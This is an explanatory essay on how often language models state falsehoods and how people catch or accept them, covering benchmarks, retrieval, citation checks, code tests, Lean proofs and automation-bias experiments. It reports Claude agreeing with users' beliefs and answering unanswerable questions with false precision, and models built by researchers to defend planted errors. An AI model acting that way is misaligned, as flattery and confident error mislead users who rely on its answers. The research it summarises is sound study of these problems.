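### Hard questions and ordinary work

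Scores depend on the test, so none of these figures is the error rate a user should expect in everyday use. SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, also asks short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of them correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 54%. Because the model was the same, the 18-point gap comes from the questions and the test conditions. We also can't tell from the 72.1% accuracy how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

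AA-Omniscience is designed to be hard. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of more and less reliable models may not hold for easier or harder questions. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions for version 1.1, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Most everyday questions concern better-known facts, on which models should make far fewer errors.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because hard questions can supply most of the errors even if they are rare. Suppose a clerk asks 1,000 questions, of which 950 are easy and 50 are hard. If the model is wrong on 0.5% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, she gets about five errors from the easy questions and six from the hard ones. The overall error rate is only 1.1%, but more than half of the errors fall in the 5% of questions where she is least likely to notice them. (The split between easy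 and hard questions is invented, as is the 0.5%.)

Artificial Analysis' instructions tell models that declining is better than being wrong, which few users do. Kalai's team found that models abstain more when the instructions penalise errors, so a model with a 4% hallucination rate on the test may have a higher rate in normal conversation.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. Each answer on the test is a single name, date or number, while a typical chatbot report contains dozens of statements. If each of 30 statements has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the report has a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

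The test has other gaps:

- The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. A manufacturer in Poland who asks about Polish contract law can learn little from the scores.
- All errors count equally, so a wrong software version costs a model as much as a wrong dose.
- Overall scores hide differences between fields. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

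The team's selection of questions could exaggerate progress somewhat. It used 2025 models to make sure the original questions were hard, which may have removed questions those models happened to answer well, and later models had no part in that selection. Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect, and they matter more as models improve, because faulty questions make up a larger share of the 21% that Fable 5.2 misses than of the 64% that Claude 4.1 Opus missed. Neither effect looks big enough to explain a rise of nearly 40 points on the original questions.

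### Does "untethered" fit the models of late 2026?

"Untethered" is now plainly wrong as a description of the models' factual recall. Arkansas has 75 counties, so a model with no information about the farm would name the right one about once in 75 attempts, and its chances would often be worse for a heating value or a version number. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of such questions right without consulting any source, which it could not do unless its answers depended closely on the facts in its training text.

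The word fits better for questions that a model can't answer. Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to these more often than it declines, even though its instructions favour declining. About one in eight of its definite answers is false, and readers can't easily tell which, because a wrong county looks just like a right one. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives false answers under the same instructions. So the first part of the worry, that models state falsehoods often enough to matter, applies much more strongly to some current models than to others, at least on specialist questions.

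A buyer who can't check answers would do well to choose a cautious model, but general rankings are a poor guide to caution. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yet when it failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 73% of the time rather than declining to answer.

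## Tying answers to sources, tests and proofs

AA-Omniscience makes models answer from memory, but short factual questions become much easier when models can look things up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions appear to be faulty, so there is little room for scores to improve.

Most work differs from answering SimpleQA questions. A lawyer reviewing a contract, for example, needs dozens of statements about a document that isn't on the web, and a person or a tool has to check them. Retrieved documents are the weakest safeguard and formal proof is the strongest. Citations, a second model and software tests fall in between.

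### Retrieving documents

Retrieval adds passages from the web or a firm's files to the user's request before the model answers. Basic retrieval does not check whether the answer matches the passages or whether the passages are true. The supply contract with the 90-day notice period illustrates four ways it can fail.

| Failure | In the supply contract | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong document | It returns an expired version with a 30-day period | Checking the date on the document |
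| The document is itself wrong | It returns a colleague's memo that gives the period as 30 days | Opening the contract |
| The summary distorts the document | The contract says 90 days and the answer says 30 | Comparing the answer with the contract |
| The citation does not support the sentence | The answer says 90 days but cites the payment clause | Reading the cited clause |

In the first two cases, the answer matches its source, so comparing them reveals nothing. In the fourth, the answer is true, but the citation doesn't support it.

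*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests from Google that measures searching and summarising separately. The search test has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search engine. One question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, so the model has to identify the creator, find his films and compare their dates. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly and declined 4.4%, so it was wrong on about 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 73.2% correctly but declined 16.9%, so it was wrong on about 10%. The test marks only the final answer, so some of these errors may come from poor reasoning.

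The grounding test gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, so it doesn't have to search. It tells the model to use only that document and asks for a long answer, such as a summary. The raters who wrote the requests avoided any that needed expert knowledge or mathematics. Even so, the best score in the launch results was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Each score is the share of whole answers that passed, so the share of sentences that were wrong could be lower than the share of answers that failed. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason for models to contradict a document they have been given, yet in late 2025 the leading models still strayed from their documents fairly often.

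Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor on search but 5 points lower on grounding. A firm whose staff mostly summarise their own files would learn little from a model's search score.

Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries depart from the source, has replaced its test with a larger, harder one intended to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low error rate on an easy summarisation test is weak evidence that a model will summarise a forty-page contract accurately.

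These checks don't catch errors in the source document. If the memo wrongly gives 30 days, a faithful summary will repeat the error and pass.

### When an outside signal should change the answer

Even the right document may not change a language model's answer. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to work out when a document should change the answer. In it, a stream of 0s and 1s comes from one of two sources. One source always alternates between 0 and 1, and the other tosses a fair coin. A predictor sees only the digits.

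Suppose the digits have alternated so far, and the predictor is 80% sure that they come from the alternating source. It gives another alternation a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the digits come from the coin, the correct probability is 0.5. The predictor has used its evidence correctly but is still far too confident, because the digits don't identify their source.

Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap and expresses it in bits of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and a 90:10 prediction has about 0.47, so the gap is about 0.53 bits. The predictor can't calculate this gap from the digits alone, because the calculation depends on which source produced them. A model's stated confidence therefore can't replace an outside check.

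Now add a signal that names the source and is right with probability γ. Let π be the probability that the predictor gave to the wrong source before it saw the signal. If the signal names the right source, the probability of the wrong one becomes

(1 − γ)π / [(1 − γ)π + γ(1 − π)].

This falls below one half exactly when γ is greater than π, so a correct signal changes the predictor's answer only if the signal's reliability is greater than the predictor's confidence in its wrong answer.

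The same formula applies to the notice period. Suppose 30 days is so common in the contracts a model was trained on that the model assigns it a probability of 80%, and 90 days a probability of 20%. It then retrieves a page that lists 90 days. If such pages are right 70% of the time, the model should still assign 30 days a probability of 63%. If they are right 90% of the time, that falls to 31%, and it reaches zero only if they are always right.

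Discounting a doubtful page is often sensible, and it does harm here only because the usual notice period is wrong for this contract. Trusting pages is also risky. A model that is 80% sure of the right answer and treats pages as 90% reliable will abandon that answer after reading one wrong page.

Corielli adds that the model must also have learned to treat the signal as evidence. Otherwise, a passage can contain the right figure and still not affect the answer.

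His toy model is untested by any experiments he reports, and nobody knows the values of π or γ for a real request. But it explains why adding more text on the same topic may not help, and why a firm should give the language model the signed contract instead of a memo about it.

### Citations

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it helps only if the source exists and supports the claim. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models' citations on both points. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second model, in the role of the user, generates two follow-up questions. The instructions require the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims.

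For tasks outside programming, an automated judge extracts individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads the full text where it can. A claim fails if its reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. In the paper's example, the judge would fail the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but its questions must have answers that do not change over time.

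Web search cut the average failure rate across the four fields from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. The team also reports the two kinds of failure separately for questions about research papers.

| Research questions | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
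| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search mostly eliminated invented references, but it did much less to make the references support the text. With search, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims had a sound reference that did not support them. A reader who checked only that each paper existed would miss nearly all of these unsupported claims.

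Part of the explanation is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT cited more research papers, so Claude's lower rate may partly reflect sources that are easier to read.

These percentages include true statements with poor citations, so they are not rates of falsehood. The questions are hard by design. The models are about a year old, and current ones probably fail less often, given how much factual recall has improved since.

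The legal results are less encouraging. Search lowered Opus 4.5's failure rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Most of these questions come from an earlier Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which tested commercial legal research tools in 2024. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although their makers had advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. The similar rates in the two studies don't show a lack of progress, because the Stanford team graded whole answers from specialised products, while Fan and colleagues graded single claims from general-purpose models.

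Poor sourcing is also common outside law. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. In both this study and HalluHard, sourcing failed often enough that a citation is weak evidence that the statement it accompanies is true.

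Incorrect references can also persist through a conversation. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, probably because each new request includes the model's earlier replies. Checking an answer in a new conversation may therefore work better than asking a follow-up question.

### A second model as checker

Reading sources takes time. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking roughly 120 claims for HalluHard because they had to understand the papers first. Developers therefore often give another model the answer and some evidence, and use it to check whether the evidence supports the answer.

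For each claim, HalluHard's judge runs up to five rounds of searches, downloads the most promising pages and PDFs, picks out the relevant passages and gives a verdict. It agreed with the postgraduates on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content, so the judge came fairly close to human consistency, though the comparison covers only ten answers in one field. An earlier checker called SAFE agreed with them on 81.8% of content. SAFE reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns, which can leave out the table or footnote needed to check a claim.

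One of the judges that Cheng and colleagues tested checks image descriptions for contradictions with facts that human annotators have listed. It caught 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, and 63% of its alarms were correct. In the earlier formula for uncaught errors, g, the share that an outside check catches, would be about 0.78. A model with a 10% error rate would then have an uncaught error rate of 2.2%, and someone would have to look into a fair number of false alarms.

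That calculation may be too optimistic for a firm, because Google's judge had a list of correct facts to work from. A firm that wants a model to check a contract review has the contract but no such list. Human-annotated examples can help here too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a checker that uses a pool of hallucinations annotated by people, and its developers report that this substantially improves its judgments.

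The checker also needs evidence the first model did not have or did not use. Corielli counts another model as an outside observer if it has access to different evidence. If the second model only rereads the answer, it may well judge 30 days plausible for the same reason the first model did. Ceron's warning about comparing chatbots applies here too. A firm gets a much more useful check if it gives the second model the contract and requires it to quote the sentence containing the notice period than if it only asks whether the review looks right.

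### Running code against tests

A developer can check software without depending on anyone's reading, by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

This catches many of the errors that HalluHard counts in its programming questions, such as calls to functions that don't exist. With search switched on, 29.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's programming answers and 15.8% of GPT-5.2's contained at least one invented package, import or function call. These errors are common but usually easy to find. For example, a model might use a function called "read_jsonl" from the data library pandas, which has no such function. Python stops with an error message when it reaches that line. (An invented package is more dangerous if someone has published malicious code under that name.)

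Corielli considers programming a favourable case for language models because existing code, error messages and test results provide much of the information the model needs as text, and because a compiler rejects faulty code however plausible it looks.

But tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate the last day on which the manufacturer can give notice. The contract requires 90 days, but the program subtracts three calendar months. A developer tests it with a renewal date of 1 March 2027 and gets 1 December 2026, which is correct because those three months have 90 days. For a renewal on 1 May 2027, the program gives 1 February, but the right answer is 31 January. If the manufacturer waited until the program's date to give notice, it would be a day late.

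Tests can also contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If the developer mistakenly believes the notice period is 30 days, she will write a test that expects 30 days, and a program with the same error will pass it. The risk is greater when one model writes both the code and the tests. In that case, someone needs to work out the expected dates by hand from the contract.

### Machine-checked proof

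A proof can cover every case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, an author writes a statement, the definitions it uses and a proof. A small program at Lean's core then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how far this can go. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis held that the worst-case time always grows at least as fast as 2 to the power δn, for some fixed δ above zero.

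In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI's model to accept its refutation, because Lean has checked the steps.

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that even when a machine has checked a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended. If the Lean definition of a 3-SAT puzzle accidentally allowed only puzzles with no conditions, a fast algorithm would trivially exist, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The same would happen if the definition of a computing step allowed unlimited work. A reader must therefore check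 the statement and every definition it depends on, and make sure that nobody has added an axiom that assumes the conclusion. This requires expertise, but the statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He finds that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker running-time bound than the one in the paper's main theorem. Any subexponential bound for 3-SAT is enough to refute ETH, and Szeider confirms that the weaker bound is subexponential. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) presents the weaker theorem as a shortcoming, which it is for a reader who wants the paper's exact bound.

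Novaknown also conflates two checks in its headline about Anthropic. Lean verified Anthropic's formal proof. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that AI models compared that proof with the printed version, with no mechanical check. An error in the comparison could therefore leave a mistake in the printed text, but it couldn't make the formal theorem false.

Szeider also calculated how large a puzzle must be before the new algorithm beats trying every assignment. The version that attains the main theorem's bound does so only on puzzles with at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true and important to computer scientists, but a company that hoped to use it to schedule deliveries faster would gain nothing. Lean can't prevent this misunderstanding, because the formal statement contains no claim about puzzles of practical size.

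### Work that has such a check, and work that doesn't

Very little office work involves proving a formal statement, but much of it can be partly checked by software. A program can compare a quotation with the contract word for word, or confirm that a set of accounts agrees with the bank balance. Each check catches only certain errors, so the accounts will still agree with the bank balance if a model has recorded a repair as an investment.

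Jadad (2025), in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most*, distinguishes work that people can check before they act, such as code and structured data, from decisions whose results arrive too late, such as entering a new market or committing capital. By the time a firm learns that such a decision was wrong, it has already spent the money and given up the alternatives.

Jadad's remedy is a long series of prompts instructing the model to challenge its user and admit uncertainty. He tried it with seven models on three imagined business ventures. The initial prompts worked at first, but under pressure the models started agreeing with him again, so he added further steps to prevent this. He was the only human participant and judged the results himself, and he did not measure whether the decisions were any better. The distinction seems sound, but there is little evidence for the remedy.

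Legal judgment falls between the two. In one of HalluHard's sample questions, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness will testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The question is whether this testimony is admissible. A model might answer no and cite the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court. But American courts make an exception for statements about what the speaker intends to do, so that answer is probably wrong. Checking the citation would not reveal the problem, because the rule exists and the model described it correctly. Only someone who knew to look for the exception would object.

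A firm can still reduce how much it leaves to judgment. The manufacturer's decision about whether to renew his supply contract depends on the notice period, what he has paid so far and whether the supplier will keep delivering on time. Software can check the notice period against the contract and the payments against his invoices. He can look at past deliveries to judge whether the supplier will deliver on time next year, but no document can confirm it.

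## Why people accept wrong answers, and what makes them check

Where no test or proof covers a statement, someone has to read it and notice if it is wrong. Many firms have a language model write the draft and a professional approve it, assuming the professional will catch the mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this assumption does not always hold, because reviewers have biases of their own.

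Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in 1996 in work on automated cockpits. A pilot may act on a false alarm, or miss a real problem because no alarm sounded. Around the same time, John Lee and Neville Moray studied when operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant left control to the automation and when they took over. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Parasuraman and Riley described overuse and underuse of automation as opposite failures in 1997, so the field has long treated ignoring good advice as an error too.

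A pilot can compare a cockpit alarm, which is only a signal, with other instruments. A language model gives reasons along with its answer, and the reader may have no evidence against the answer until she does the work herself.

### A chatbot secretly set to be wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people follow a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

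Participants with access to the assistant could open a chat window beside each problem and ask GPT-4o anything. For each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the problems right. Another 238 had access to the assistant, and they got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14 (rounded to 15 in the paper's abstract). People opened the chat for just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

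The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence because many people would have reached the same wrong answer alone. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that counting agreement can't separate people who relied on the advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how many switch. Shaw and Nave didn't do this, but their comparison group allows a rough estimate. If the assistant affected only the problems on which people opened the chat, the 14-point fall in accuracy across all problems corresponds to a fall of about 27 points on the problems where they opened it. That would mean that, on balance, about one in four consultations with the faulty assistant turned a right answer into a wrong one.

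The assistant also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice. Still, the answers they felt surer of were more likely to be right.

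A second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. Everyone had the assistant for all but one problem, and on that one the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those with the time limit got 71.3% right when its advice was correct, much better than people with no limit did alone, but only 12.1% right when its advice was wrong.

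Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep judging the result. The distinction is sensible, but they infer surrender from people's answers rather than from their reasoning, so someone who tried to check the advice and reached the same wrong answer on their own counts as having surrendered.

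Across the pooled experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and got the problem right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong the remaining 7.1%. In the invented figures of the earlier contract example, the lawyer caught 80% of the errors that reached her, and later 40%. The participants here caught and corrected about 20%, though on problems chosen because they mislead people.

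Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, resisted it better. Ibrahim and colleagues add that readers tend to take an unhedged statement as a confident one, and that people struggle to predict from a model's successes where it will fail. For example, a lawyer who sees that a model has summarised the payment clause perfectly may expect it to get the notice period right too.

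### Doctors with training in AI

Logic puzzles are a poor guide to professional work, and most of Shaw and Nave's participants probably had little practice at them. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and their colleagues in Lahore ran a test closer to professional work for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

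*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The registration describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three doctors who didn't know which group a response came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

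Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The two groups' average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. With only 22 doctors in each group, one group may by chance contain stronger doctors, so researchers often use a statistical model to estimate the gap between comparable groups. The adjusted gap is larger than the raw one, which suggests that the group with flawed advice had a slight advantage on the factors in the model. The abstract doesn't list those factors, so the raw gap is easier to interpret, though both gaps are large.

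Both figures are also averages that include three cases in which the advice was sound for both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those, the raw gap on the three flawed cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger still.

The trial shows that flawed advice could still mislead these doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because no untrained doctors took part. It also had no group working without the model, so the doctors given flawed advice may have done better or worse than they would have alone. The patients were fictitious, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again or order a test, and may find evidence against the recommendation.

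### Carelessness or reasonable trust?

In both projects, the researchers planted errors in about half of the advice. Chatbots make errors less often than that on most tasks, and someone whose chatbot has usually been right has some reason to believe its next answer. Shaw and Nave also write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy.

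Their own results support this more strongly than the word "surrender" suggests. Averaged over correct and wrong advice, people with the assistant in the first experiment got about 51% of the problems right, compared with 46% for people working alone. The assistant helped on balance even though the researchers had made it wrong half the time. On the same figures, it would need to be right only about 36% of the time for people to break even. If it were right 95% of the time, they would get 69% of the problems right. (These estimates assume that people would follow it just as often whatever its record.)

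The benefit is that large because people did so badly alone. By contrast, the lawyer reviewing the supply contract will read "90 days" correctly nearly every time if she opens it, so the model's advice about the notice period can hardly improve her accuracy and could easily reduce it. The advice can save her time, but whether that is worth the extra errors is a separate question.

One way to tell carelessness from reasonable trust is to see whether people do better when they have a reason to. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid 238 of 450 participants $0.20 for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether their answer was correct.

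| Share of problems answered correctly | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With correct advice | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With wrong advice | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants who got the bonus and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so general suspicion of the assistant doesn't explain the difference. Many of them were telling good advice from bad, which suggests that many of the others could have done so too but didn't.

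That is the best evidence here that people check less than they are able to. It is weaker evidence that they were unreasonable, because participants without the bonus earned nothing extra for a correct answer and lost nothing by saving effort. The feedback also showed people that the assistant made mistakes, which gave them a good reason to trust it less. Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

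The bonus and feedback also did not narrow the accuracy gap between answering with wrong advice and answering with no advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points without the bonus and feedback and by 18.7 points with them, because accuracy without the assistant rose more than accuracy with wrong advice did. Each participant answered only one problem without the assistant, so the apparent widening may be due to chance. Averaged over correct and wrong advice, people who received the bonus and feedback did about as well with the assistant (63.3%) as without it. By then they were accurate enough on their own that an assistant that was wrong half the time did not help them overall.

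A newer study used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked, to try to rule out the possibility that people had good reason to trust it. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without the model got 27% of the questions right and said they didn't know on 44%. With the model, they got 9% right and said they didn't know on 3%. Paying them for accuracy raised these figures to only 16% and 8%.

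The fall in "I don't know" answers is the more worrying result. If all these percentages are shares of the same answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%, and most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said that they didn't know. People who use a model that guesses instead of abstaining can evidently become less likely to abstain themselves. But the study's design doesn't fully rule out that their trust in the model was reasonable. People bring expectations from the chatbots they normally use, and unless they knew how bad this one was at these questions, they had little reason to expect it to be wrong most of the time.

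People also reject correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together. A firm wants its staff to reject only the wrong advice, and a safeguard that makes them reject more advice of every kind could lower their accuracy.

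### How people defer in real use

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described his experiments as a clean demonstration, not a complete map of how people use AI. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because researchers haven't planted the errors and often can't tell which answers were wrong.

The largest such study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic and its academic collaborators. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They used Claude models to read the conversations so that no researcher saw a user's messages without permission. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

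The ratings covered three risks: that the conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgments, and that the user would hand over personal decisions or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common involved false beliefs, a risk the model rated as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

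Rates differed by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A programmer can run the code to see if it fails, but someone who asks whether her partner is manipulating her has no such test, and the model has heard only her side.

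In the cases with at least a moderate risk of false beliefs, Claude agreed with what the user already believed, or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer, such as what another person was secretly thinking. It did this far more often than it invented facts, which was rare. Users mostly sought these answers, asking "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and usually accepted the reply without pushing back. In the most extreme cases, people had the model write dozens of messages to a romantic partner and sent them nearly word for word, so the model largely determined what they said even though they kept formal authority over what they sent.

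Sharma and colleagues found that some people who sent messages Claude had written later regretted it, telling Claude "it wasn't me". But people who had acted on a false belief mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to check the next answer either.

The study covers more than automation bias, but it would probably miss a user who simply believed a wrong notice period, because the rating model would have no contract to compare the answer with. The rates mostly describe what could go wrong in a conversation, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. The team saw signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and it thinks its figures for actual harm are probably too low. The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale.

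Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk. Among rated conversations, these became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team doesn't know why, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain it. But if people like the answers they should be checking, their approval won't lead developers to discourage such answers, and training on that approval may encourage them.

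In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to detect overreliance from what people do on screen. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a version of GPT-4 with planted errors. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The model's summary of the article contained 11 errors and its travel advice contained 20. If a participant questioned an error, the model defended it.

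People who let fewer errors through tended to scroll through the task before turning to the model, and several said they already had an outline in mind. On the trip-planning task, they pasted text one to three times a minute and often edited it afterwards. People who let more errors through pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little. On the survival task, the people who let more errors through moved back and forth between the model's ranking and their own, copying one item at a time.

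One small group hesitated before writing to the model, asked it follow-up questions, and then accepted its answers. Their doubts were justified, but they took them back to the model, which was certain to confirm the error. A lawyer who suspects that a model has given the wrong notice period should check the contract, because asking the model "are you sure?" may only produce a more persuasive version of the same mistake.

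These are correlations, and some are based on fewer than ten people. People who read the task first may simply be more careful, in which case forcing everyone else to read it would achieve little. The researchers also told participants to use the model and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it. The study is useful in practice because software can count pastes and edits as they happen, whereas most errors are discovered much later, if at all. A firm could use these counts to warn only the people who seem not to be reading, though staff may reasonably object to having their typing monitored.

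### What makes people check

After its first trial, the Lahore team tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

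The percentage was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% average 70% and give a red light, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90% and give an orange one. Even a green light came with a standard caution.

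Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or larger than the raw gap in the first trial. The two trials don't show how much of the damage the signals undo, because they used different models and doctors, and the second had no group with error-free advice.

The study's design probably also makes the signals look better than they would in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three rating models would have been unlikely to make the same mistakes themselves. But language models tend to share the mistakes they make on their own. When all three rating models share ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A test on errors that ChatGPT made unprompted would show how often this happens.

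There is even less evidence for the other safeguards. The table shows raw results, and its rows are not directly comparable because the doctors' scores come from a marking scheme, while the other figures are proportions of answers.

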